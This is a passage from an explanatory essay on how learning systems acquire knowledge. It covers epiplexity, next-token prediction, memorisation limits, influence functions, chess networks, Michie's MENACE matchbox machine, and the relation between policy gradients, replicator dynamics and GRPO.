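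The minimax program would also take too long to run on chess. There are about 10^47 possible positions, so a computer that processed a billion billion per second would need about 3 × 10^21 years, more than a hundred billion times the age of the universe. A player with limited time must instead rely on a long list of regularities about such things as material, king safety and pawn structure, none of which appears in the minimax program. In noughts and crosses, a computer can run minimax almost instantly, so it doesn't need such a list.

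Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero this way. They argue that the computation in self-play produced the information in its weights, although the best strategy contains very little information for an observer with unlimited time. They base this on an analogy with systems such as the automata, and did not measure the epiplexity of AlphaZero's play.

One test of the explanation is to apply the definition of epiplexity to AlphaZero's training program, which is also short. An observer with enough time to repeat all 44 million training games could use that program as P and would not need a copy of the weights. For this observer, the epiplexity of AlphaZero's play is at most the length of the training program, however large the network is. The weights hold a lot of structure only for observers with less time, such as a player who has to move within five seconds. The definition therefore does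 not support saying that AlphaZero created a fixed number of megabytes of knowledge, because the number depends on how much time the observer has.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, makes a related point about simulations of financial crises. A risk model can learn a great deal from simulated prices, but the epiplexity of those prices can collapse if the model also receives the simulator's code and has time to run it or find a shortcut through it. Someone who has read the rules of chess has, in effect, the code for perfect play, but still plays badly because they don't have time to run it.

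### Created, or made accessible?

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue instead, in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, that computation makes existing information accessible but cannot create information about an outside world. For example, factoring a large number may take enormous effort, but the number already determines its factors.

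They illustrate this with a list of n entries, all 0 except for a single 1 in an unknown position. The full list identifies the position exactly, which is worth log₂ n bits. A learner who can inspect only b entries gains, on average,

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b)

bits. With 1,024 entries the full list is worth 10 bits. A learner who inspects 512 of them has an even chance of finding the 1 and gaining all 10 bits, and otherwise gains 1 bit by ruling out half the list, for an average of 5.5. More inspection raises the gain towards 10 but never beyond it, and the list itself does not change. More generally, Zenil and colleagues define accessible information as the most that any procedure within a given computing budget can extract from the evidence. It can only grow with the budget, up to the ceiling that the data processing inequality sets.

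Their definition fits chess if one draws a position at random and asks for its result under perfect play. The result is a win, a draw or a loss, so it carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. The position and the rules determine the result, but a player with no time to think can extract none of that information. A compute budget large enough for self-play training makes more of it accessible, and unlimited minimax search would give all of it.

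Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Both groups accept the theorems and agree that what an observer can get from data depends on the available computation. They differ partly because they measure different things. Accessible information is how much a player can find out about positions, while epiplexity is the length of the program the player needs to do so. Epiplexity can therefore fall as the computing budget grows, as it did with rule 54, but accessible information cannot.

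This is also why epiplexity can exceed the length of the program that generated the data. It appears to do so with rule 54 and in experiments where Finzi and colleagues hid part of a process's input. They suspect this excess has no general limit, but have not proved it. Similarly, a long book of theorems can follow from one page of axioms. Two people can agree on everything the mathematicians did, even if one says they created the book and the other says they found what the axioms implied.

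The disagreement is substantive when the inputs do not determine a fact. AlphaZero could not learn from any amount of self-play which openings human grandmasters find hardest to defend, because the rules of chess do not determine that. Zenil and colleagues therefore distinguish between computing more from the same evidence and acquiring new evidence through observation or experiment. Finzi and colleagues note that if a large enough computer could simulate the processes behind natural data, synthetic data could replace all of it. But simulating the actual world requires the right laws and starting conditions, which someone has to learn by observing it.

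Zenil and colleagues do not count self-play as a closed loop, because the rules still determine who won. A program trained only to reproduce its own moves would at best stay as it was.

### How much structure, but not how useful

Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer can extract, whatever that structure is about. Finzi and colleagues emphasise that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular task.

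Their chess experiment shows both the promise of the measure and this limit. They trained language models on records of games from the website Lichess, in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to work out which moves could have led to it. In the classical theories, the order does not change the total information. The position-first version was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity, at least once the models had enough computation to learn more than surface statistics.

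Finzi and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples of each. The position-first model was clearly more accurate at judging, on a nine-step scale, which side had the better position. The two models did about equally well at solving difficult chess puzzles. The extra structure apparently included a better representation of the board, which helped with judging positions but made little difference to solving puzzles.

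## Where does a next-token predictor's knowledge come from?

Much of a base model's training text records the results of people's trial and error. A cook who ruins a sauce nine times and gets it right on the tenth writes down the tenth recipe. Chess authors recommend the openings that held up in tournaments, and programmers publish the version of the code that ran. The model benefits from this selection without repeating the trials. The selection is loose, though, because people also write down rumours, jokes and mistakes, and often leave out what seems too obvious to mention.

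Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, build a general account of language models on this dependence. They argue that we should see a language model as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, like print or a library catalogue, rather than as an intelligent agent. They also compare it to a market price, which condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and Shalizi restate the view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) and call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

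Controlled experiments contradict the strongest form of the view, that a language model can only pass on what people already know. In these experiments, models have learned methods that their sources did not use and have performed better than the best of those sources. Farrell and colleagues hold a weaker form of the view, which is harder to test. They expect models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in the training data or entirely new, but they also think models could help find patterns that no individual has noticed.

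### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Finzi and colleagues quote a 2019 example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Near the end of a murder mystery, the text reveals the killer's name. Sutskever argued that a model able to predict the name must have worked it out from the evidence. The mystery's author may never have made that inference, because an author can choose the killer first and add the clues afterwards.

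Suppose a model must predict the culprit's name in a detective novel with six equally likely suspects. If it ignores the clues and gives each name a probability of 1/6, its loss on the name is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If it uses the clues and gives the right name a probability of 90 per cent, its loss is only 0.15 bits, so training favours weights that carry out the inference. But training also favours anything else that lowers the loss, such as memory of a plot summary or a learned pattern that the obvious suspect in this genre is usually innocent. Inference also lowers the loss by only about 2.5 bits over the whole novel. The example shows that inference would reduce the loss, but not that a model learns to do it.

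Finzi and colleagues tested the idea where such shortcuts are not available. They took a row of 32 random cells, applied the automaton rule 30 four times, and hid h cells of the original row. A network saw the remaining cells and had to predict the final row, one cell at a time. (Networks learned nothing about rule 30 in the experiment described earlier, but that one ran for 48 steps.)

The network has to work out missing cells, whereas the program that generates these data starts with all of them. The effect of a cell spreads by at most one position per step in each direction, so h neighbouring hidden cells can make up to h + 8 cells of the final row uncertain. A network that guessed each of these separately would incur loss on every one. It can reduce the total loss to h bits, one for each hidden cell, by using the first cells of the final row to rule out some of the 2^h possible combinations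 of hidden cells and then predicting the later cells from the combinations that remain.

The loss did fall to h bits. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the networks had learned to test all 2^h possibilities. Epiplexity, the amount of structure the networks extracted from the data, also grew as more cells were hidden, as long as the task remained learnable.

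A second experiment used sequences made from a set of eight symbols. For each sequence, a program generated a random table with one row per symbol, giving the probabilities of the next symbol. It then generated 512 symbols from the table and hid h of the rows. A network that is given the row for the current symbol can look up the probabilities. If the row is hidden, the network has to estimate them from the sequence so far. For example, if symbol C has occurred 20 times and A has followed it 12 times, A has roughly a 60 per cent chance of coming next.

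The networks learned to look up the visible rows first and to estimate the hidden ones later. When some rows were visible and some hidden, the final loss matched the theoretical value for using both methods. Epiplexity was higher in these mixed cases than when all rows were visible or all were hidden, because a network needs only one method when the rows are all of one kind. The generating program uses only the lookup.

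Finzi and colleagues offer these results as a reply to the view that a model trained by prediction can at best match the process that produced its data. That view is correct about the probabilities, because no predictor has a lower average loss than one that gives the true probabilities. But a program can produce a sequence without being able to calculate its probability. When part of the cause is hidden, calculating the probabilities requires inference that producing the sequence does not. As with perfect chess, a short brute-force program could do the calculation, but it would usually take too long, so a network needs additional methods.

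The experiments refute the general claim that a predictor can contain only the methods that produced its data. Ordinary text also often omits the process that produced it. "17 × 24 = 408" omits the calculator, and the record of a chess game omits the twenty minutes a player spent on one move. The experiments do not establish how often large language models learn the underlying inference in such cases, because real text allows many more shortcuts than rows of random cells do.

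### Outperforming the people in the data

A predictor can also play better than every player whose games it learned from. Suppose ten chess players face the same position. Each plays the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise makes their own particular mistake, which none of the others makes. In their pooled games, the best move has a share of 40 per cent and each of the ten mistakes has 6 per cent. A model that predicts these games perfectly learns those percentages. It plays only as well as the players if it picks moves at random in those proportions, but it plays the best move every time if it always picks the most probable one.

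Developers control this choice with a setting called *temperature*. The usual method raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, the best move has a 40 per cent chance at a temperature of 1, 82 per cent at 0.5, and 99.5 per cent at 0.25. Lowering the temperature has the effect of taking a majority vote among the players.

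The vote works only if the players' errors differ. If all ten make the same mistake, it has a probability of 60 per cent against 40 per cent for the best move, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the best move's probability to 31 per cent.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the effect its name and worked out when it occurs. They assume that the model is ideal and has unlimited data, and that the experts all face the same situations equally often. At a temperature of 1, the model's average score equals the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot beat the best of them. At a low enough temperature, it can beat the best expert if and only if its most probable choices score better on average than that expert does. This happens with a single expert who is usually right and otherwise chooses at random, and with several experts who are each reliable in different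 situations and choose at random elsewhere.

They then trained networks of 50 million weights on Lichess games written as lists of moves. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One network learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another from those up to 1,300, and a third from those up to 1,500. At a temperature close to 0, the first two played at about 1,500, while the third did not exceed the rating limit of its training games.

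Zhang and colleagues found that, at low temperature, the moves of the network limited to 1,000 matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6 per cent. The network's estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but most of this came from large gains in a few positions. This is consistent with low temperature removing occasional blunders.

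They explain the third network's failure by proposing that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes additional random errors, but that a 1,500 player differs from a 2,000 player in more than random errors. Stronger players would then share more of their weaknesses, and a vote cannot remove a shared weakness. In common positions, the moves in the 1,500 data did vary less than those in the other two datasets. This fits the explanation, but three datasets are too few to establish the cause.

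Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish voting from two other ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained language models on paragraphs the experts wrote.

- **Voting** worked as in the chess example. When each of 100 experts had only 20 per cent of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly.
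- **Selection** works even if non-experts share a misconception, as long as people write more about what they know. Lawyers write most of the text about contracts, so the most common statement about contracts may be right even if most people are wrong about them. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, the model came close to perfect accuracy, although each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts.
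- **Combination** produces answers that no single expert has. One expert may know that Ada's teacher was Ben, and another that Ben was born in Lund, but neither knows where Ada's teacher was born. The model answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, against 20 per cent for a simple guessing method. When it wrote out the intermediate step (here, "Ben"), it got over 60 per cent.

Combination was much harder for the model than the other two, even though it knew nearly all the individual facts. Writing out the step helps because it leaves two questions, each of which some expert can answer.

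These results contradict the claim that a model can know no more than the best-informed person in its data. They are consistent with a weaker claim, that a model knows only what its sources knew collectively and what follows from that. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts. Abreu and colleagues note that their three categories leave out the discovery of new skills.

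### How much can a model memorise?

If a model could store all its training text, it could answer many questions by finding the right passage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage capacity by training networks on random data. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Since no pattern connects the sequences, a network can predict one better than chance only if it has memorised some of it. The number of bits its predictions save in encoding the sequence shows how much it has memorised.

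As the dataset grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. A network with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Across networks of different sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the additional bits did not hold memorised data.

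The exact limit depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test on its own networks and found about 0.8 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, based on artificial facts.

Even the highest of these figures is far too low for a model to store its training text word for word. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model would have about one bit for every twelve tokens, if the figure still applies at that size.

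Morris and colleagues also trained networks on web text. The networks memorised individual passages when the dataset was small enough to fit within their capacity. With larger datasets, they held less information about particular passages and became better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a full network can improve only by storing information that helps with many passages.

A procedure for long multiplication takes far less space to store than a table of products, and it also works for longer numbers. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and each product takes about 20 bits, so a complete table would take about 16 million bits, or 4.5 million weights at 3.6 bits per weight.

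Isolated facts do not compress this way, because knowing one person's birthday does not help predict another's. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion weights, even with 100 passes through the data. A model of limited size therefore has to leave out many rare facts, though it may have learned the common procedures well.

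When the set of web texts was large, the networks completed training passages word for word no more often than passages outside the training set, so their successful completions came from general prediction rather than memory. However, Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates. Without that step, a model would train thousands of times on a famous speech that appears on thousands of web pages, and it might well memorise the speech even if it stored almost nothing specific about the average page.

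### Which texts does a model learn from?

The direct way to find out whether a document mattered is to train the model again without it. This is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with *influence functions*. The influence of a training document z on an answer q is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the prediction loss, and ∇L is its slope with respect to every weight. If the slopes for z and q point in similar directions, a training step on the document also makes the answer more probable. H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. For large models, researchers can only approximate H⁻¹.

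Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million training documents by how much each one influenced the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope between two points.

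For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they existed elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions, and the most influential ones often showed how to calculate a slope, in formulas or code. Each factual question depended on a largely different set of documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models answered the mathematical questions by applying procedures learned from many documents, rather than by retrieving the answers.

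This was the first detailed evidence about the origins of reasoning in models of that size, but it depends on how well influence functions work. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested them on smaller models. They removed every sentence that contained a particular grammatical form or fact, trained a second model on the rest, and confirmed that it had not learned the form or fact. They then checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. The highest-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but many did not contain the form or fact. The broad contrast that Ruis and colleagues found between facts and procedures is therefore more credible than the ranking of any single document.

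The model may still have learned something about the target form from a high-ranked sentence that doesn't contain it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied this with 15 grammatical phenomena, such as the agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its noun ("most adults noticed themselves", not "herself"). For each one, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5 per cent of the training text), and retrained the model.

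Removing the sentences selected for a grammatical phenomenon from the training text lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing similar sentences at random. The drop was larger for all 15 phenomena and in all five models tested, although the direct examples were still in the training text. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon had almost no effect on most of the others. The selected sentences tended to share part of the phenomenon's grammatical structure rather than its words. Much of a model's knowledge of a grammatical rule thus seems to come from sentences that do not illustrate the rule.

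In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment with arithmetic. They trained small models on a mixture of web text and four kinds of artificial exercise: worked examples, single sums, verbal instructions and program code. The exercises included problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required adding and then multiplying. The main model still solved all 200 test problems of the missing kind, while models trained without the exercises solved none.

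They then went back to a point where the model was just beginning to solve these problems, and continued its training without one kind of exercise:

| Removed from training | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection of the same size | 148 |
| Verbal instructions | 144 |
| Program code | 139 |
| Single sums | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

Worked examples are probably less important for arithmetic itself than the zero result suggests, because the test problems were in the same format as the examples. A model that no longer saw that format may have failed partly because the format was unfamiliar.

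Lee and colleagues also ranked individual blocks of text by influence. Within short stretches of a single training run, the rankings accurately predicted the effect of removing blocks. When they changed the random seed or another training setting, the rankings for the same blocks were almost unrelated, but the pattern across the four kinds of exercise stayed the same. We can therefore say what kind of text a model needed to learn multiplication, but there may be no general answer to which block taught it.

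A model can learn some of these procedures from data other than human writing. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training a model on abstract data generated by simple algorithms, before any ordinary text, improved what it later learned from language, code and mathematics. In one of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, a model first trained on program code solved 130 of the 200 problems after brief training on arithmetic, while one first trained on web text solved 26.

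### Learning chess from people and from an engine

In chess, researchers can change the source of a network's knowledge while keeping the task the same. Zhang and colleagues' networks learned to predict the moves of amateurs. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, also started with human games from Lichess, but used only the positions. They had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move in every position, and trained networks to predict the evaluations. Ten million games yielded 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken one computer almost 9,000 days. To play, a network rates each legal move and chooses the one with the highest rating, without looking ahead.

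| System | What it learned from | Tree or other search | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | General text | No | 1,755 | 66.5% |
| AlphaZero's forecasts alone | Self-play | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| Network with 9 million weights | Stockfish's evaluations | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 270 million weights | Stockfish's evaluations | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations a move | Self-play | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
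| Stockfish, as used for the evaluations | Earlier Stockfish evaluations | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The ratings come from a tournament between the programs, except the rating for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model, which comes from games against other programs on Lichess. The largest network reached 2,895, grandmaster level, against people on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues are not sure why it did so much better against people. One possibility is that people resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing.

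Even Ruoss and colleagues' network with 9 million weights was far stronger than Zhang and colleagues' networks, which had 50 million. The comparison is rough, because the smaller network received the whole position and the larger ones received only the list of moves. But the larger networks learned from amateur games full of errors, while Ruoss and colleagues' networks learned from the evaluations, which were a much better guide to good moves. Memorisation cannot explain their success, since only about 1 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

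The form of the guidance also mattered. When Ruoss and colleagues trained a small network to copy only Stockfish's preferred move, it solved 65.7 per cent of the puzzles, against 83.3 per cent for one trained on the evaluations of all legal moves. Further tests suggest that the second network did better mainly because it had more training data, since a position has one preferred move but around thirty legal ones. A list of human moves gives even less information, because the chosen move may not be good.

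No network matched the version of Stockfish that supplied its training evaluations, and Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to produce a player much stronger than its teacher. Zhang and colleagues' networks could outperform the players they learned from because those players made different mistakes. Stockfish is a single, much stronger source, so its evaluations probably contain less random error to average out.

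The networks' strangest weakness also came from the evaluations. Whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the training data recorded a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether the mate took three moves or thirty. The networks therefore had no basis for preferring a shorter mate. In completely won positions they sometimes switched from one winning plan to another without finishing any, and occasionally drew or lost. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

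## How does training filter out unsuccessful strategies?

The networks that learned from Stockfish had a separate evaluation of every legal move. A system that learns by reinforcement usually gets only one score, at the end of a game or an answer, and has to use that score to tell good strategies from bad ones. In the early 1960s, the British researcher Donald Michie built a machine that did this with matchboxes and coloured beads.

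### The matchbox machine

*Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes MENACE, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. It has 287 matchboxes, one for each position that the opening player can face, with rotations and reflections counted as the same position. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square. On the machine's turn, the operator shakes and tilts the box for the current position, and the first bead to reach the front determines the move.

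After the game, the operator adjusts the three or four boxes that the machine used. A win adds three beads of the chosen colour to each box, a draw adds one, and a loss removes the chosen bead.

The box for the opening move has beads in three colours, one each for corner, edge and centre, because all other openings are equivalent by symmetry. With four beads of each colour, every opening starts with a probability of 4/12, or 33 per cent. If the machine opens in the corner and loses, three of the remaining eleven beads are corner beads, so the probability of that opening falls to 27 per cent. A win would raise it to 7/15, or 47 per cent, and a draw to 5/13, or 38 per cent, but the boxes contain no information about why a move is good.

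The last moves before a defeat are more likely to have caused it than the first. Michie therefore put fewer beads in the boxes for later moves, with three of each colour for the second move, two for the third and one for the fourth, so that adding or removing a bead there has a larger effect. At the fourth move, a single loss removes a colour completely, and the machine can never make that move in that position again, even if an earlier move had already lost the game.

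Michie also had a computer simulate the machine, with odds in place of beads. If a move has a probability of 40 per cent, its odds are 2 to 3. A win might double them to 4 to 3, which raises the probability to 57 per cent, and a loss would halve them. However many times a move loses, its probability never reaches zero. When both sides learned, they reached near-expert play within a few hundred games. When one side learned against an opponent that moved at random, it kept making some mistakes. Michie thought this was probably because the reinforcements were too strong and the program settled too early on its choice of moves.

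He then changed the program to score each result against the average of past games. A draw now counted as a success for a player that usually lost and as a failure for one that usually won. Modern algorithms make the same kind of comparison.

### From beads to the policy gradient

A neural network has no beads, but it computes a number for each action, the *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

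π(a) = e^y(a) / Σ e^y(b)

Here y(a) is the logit of action a, and the sum is over all actions. Adding 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to an action's logit doubles its odds, so Michie's program was in effect adding to and subtracting from logits.

Training should change the logits in the direction that most increases the average reward, J = Σ π(b)u(b), where u(b) is the average reward for action b. This direction is the *policy gradient*, and finding it takes two steps.

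1. Raising y(a) slightly increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and reduces the probability of every other action b at the rate π(a)π(b).
2. Multiplying each of these changes by the reward for that action and adding them up gives π(a)(1 − π(a))u(a) − Σ π(a)π(b)u(b), where the sum covers the other actions. This simplifies to

∂J/∂y(a) = π(a)[u(a) − J]

The expression in brackets is the *advantage*, A(a), which measures how much an action's reward exceeds the policy's average in the same situation. Training raises the logits of actions with above-average rewards and lowers the rest.

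In practice, u(a) is unknown, so the system estimates the gradient from samples. It draws an action, receives a reward r, and changes the logits in the direction (r − J) × ∇log π(drawn action), where ∇ is the slope with respect to every logit. The slope is 1 − π(a) for the logit of the drawn action a, and −π(b) for the logit of any other action b. The average of these changes over many draws approximates the gradient above.

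### How fast does a rare good strategy spread?

Suppose a language model uses three strategies for multiplication. It guesses 60 per cent of the time, rounds the numbers and corrects the result 30 per cent of the time, and does long multiplication 10 per cent of the time. Guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time, rounding 50 per cent and long multiplication 90 per cent. The model's average success rate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36.

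| | Guessing | Rounding | Long multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Success rate | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Advantage | −0.16 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Change in probability, replicator equation | −0.096 | 0.042 | 0.054 |
| Change in probability, softmax gradient | −0.034 | 0.024 | 0.009 |

In evolutionary theory, the *replicator equation* describes how the shares of different types in a population change. A type's share grows in proportion to its current share and to the difference between its fitness and the population's average. If we treat probabilities as shares and rewards as fitness, the rate of change is π(a)A(a). For long multiplication, this is 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.054.

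The softmax gradient produces the same three numbers, −0.096, 0.042 and 0.054, but as changes in the logits. Converting them into changes in probability brings in each strategy's probability a second time:

rate of change of π(a) = π(a)[π(a)A(a) − Σ π(b)²A(b)]

The sum is −0.0396 here, so long multiplication gains 0.1 × (0.054 + 0.0396), or about 0.009, while rounding gains 0.024. The mediocre strategy therefore gains probability faster than the best one because the model already uses it more.

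If the success rates stay fixed, long multiplication eventually wins under both equations. Its probability passes 50 per cent after about 4 units of time under the replicator equation and about 16.5 under the softmax gradient. Rounding peaks at about 47 per cent under the softmax gradient, compared with 35 per cent under the replicator equation. Larger training steps could make up for the softmax gradient's lower speed but would not lower its 47 per cent peak.

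The link between learning and the replicator equation is older than these algorithms. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) analyzes a learning model that psychologists proposed in the 1950s. In a simple version, a learner that tries action a and receives a reward r between 0 and 1 raises the action's probability, π(a), by a small fraction of r(1 − π(a)) and scales down the other probabilities to match. The expected change in π(a) is then proportional to π(a)[u(a) − J], where u(a) is the action's expected reward and J is the learner's average reward across all actions. This is the replicator equation, and Börgers and Sarin proved that the learning model converges to it as the steps become very small. A single learner can therefore change in the same way as an evolving population, without births or deaths.

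*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) showed that the extra factor of π(a) can do serious harm when the best action changes. In its example, a learner chooses heads, chooses tails or forfeits each round. It wins if it matches its opponent, who plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switches, the learner hardly ever plays tails, so the softmax gradient raises the logit for tails very slowly. The total reward it loses, compared with playing tails throughout, grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas the loss for a learner that follows the replicator equation stays constant however long the game lasts.

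As a remedy, Hennes and colleagues propose a one-line change to the algorithm that removes the factor π(a), so that the advantage updates the logit directly. In three card games whose rewards changed sign at intervals, networks trained this way adapted faster and came closer to optimal play. The drawback is that the updates are noisier when the algorithm learns from samples, because it has to divide by the probability of the action drawn to remove the factor. An action with a probability of 1 per cent therefore gets a hundredfold update when it is drawn. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) confirms that the updates vary more than those of the softmax gradient, and proposes a compromise between the two methods.

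The same two equations apply to language models. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) treats different kinds of answer as competing types and analyses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models. Plain GRPO follows the softmax equation, but adding a penalty that limits how far each small step can move the probabilities makes it follow the replicator equation. According to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), the *natural gradient*, which measures the size of a step by the change in the probabilities rather than in the logits, also gives the replicator equation.

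All these equations assume that training can adjust each strategy separately. In a real network, strategies share weights, so an update that favours long multiplication in one problem may favour it in others too. Different mechanisms may also compete to produce the same answer.

### Prediction uses the same rule on other people's output

Next-token prediction looks like a different kind of learning, but its update has almost the same form. The loss is −log π(x), where x is the token that actually comes next. Reducing it changes each logit in proportion to

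observed − predicted

where "observed" is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for every other token, and "predicted" is the model's probability. Suppose a model with only three possible tokens reads "A bishop moves along the" and gives "ranks" a probability of 0.6, "board" 0.3 and "diagonals" 0.1. If the text continues with "diagonals", the changes are −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9. Adding these numbers to the logits in full would raise the probability of "diagonals" from 10 to 31 per cent, though real training steps are far smaller.

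Both methods therefore change the weights in the direction that makes some output more probable, multiplied by a weighting factor:

| | Source of the output | Weighting factor |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The author of the text | 1 |
| Reinforcement | The model itself | The advantage, which may be negative |

If a model trained on its own outputs and gave each one a weight of 1, the updates would cancel on average. All the filtering in reinforcement learning therefore comes from the advantages used as weights. Plain next-token prediction weights every token equally, so any filtering has to happen before training, when people decide what to write and developers decide which texts to include. AlphaZero combines the two methods by learning to predict moves that its own search has already filtered.

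Next-token training and reinforcement also stop changing the model's probabilities at different points. If "diagonals" follows in 80 per cent of such texts, next-token training stops raising its probability once the model gives it 80 per cent, because the average update is then zero. Reinforcement keeps raising the probability of the best strategy as long as any other strategy remains in use.

Human filtering can have a large effect. Suppose people multiply in the same three ways as the model above, with the same probabilities and success rates, and a textbook editor prints only the correct solutions. Long multiplication then accounts for 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.36, or 25 per cent, of the printed solutions, compared with 10 per cent of the attempts. Rounding accounts for 42 per cent and guessing for 33 per cent. A model that learned to use the methods in these proportions, and carried them out as reliably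 as people do, would succeed 50 per cent of the time rather than 36 per cent, without receiving a reward.

The formula in this example, π(a)u(a)/J, is the replicator equation applied one generation at a time. The editor has done one round of selection for the model. If developers then let the model solve new problems and train it to predict only its correct answers, this second round raises the share of long multiplication to 45 per cent and the average success rate to 64 per cent. Real editors are less strict, so their selection has a weaker effect.

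### Selection needs something to select

Both equations multiply the advantage by the strategy's current probability, so a strategy with a probability of zero stays at zero however good it is. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* notes the same limit in populations that learn by imitation, where nobody will ever try an action that nobody uses at the start. A softmax policy never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has much the same effect in practice.

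Suppose a language model solves a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training uses groups of 16 attempts. The chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6 per cent, which is roughly one group in 63. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by comparing it with the others in its group, so when all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A single success in a group has a large effect, because its advantage is 3.87, compared with −0.26 for each failure.

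Some strategies are even harder to find because their first steps make things worse. DeepMind faced this problem with AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build up economies and armies and fight each other in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al.) describes a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts to build aircraft but uses them badly, it will lose more often, and training will discourage aircraft before the policy learns to use them well. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of suitable actions needed to make aircraft effective.

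AlphaStar used human games to help it explore. It first learned to predict the actions of human players, which was enough to place it above 84 per cent of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, it was penalised for moving too far from this initial policy and often rewarded for following a strategy drawn from human games. In a simplified test, AlphaStar reached a rating of 1,540 with all these uses of human data and only 149 without any. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its tree search helped it explore. AlphaStar had no such search and only a partial view of its opponent, and each game required thousands of actions, each chosen from about 10^26 possibilities.

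### Which step deserves the credit?

Even when a strategy succeeds, its score does not show which steps mattered. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. It is severe for language models because, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out, a verifier often cannot give a reward until the model has finished its answer.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) sets out the formula:

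advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

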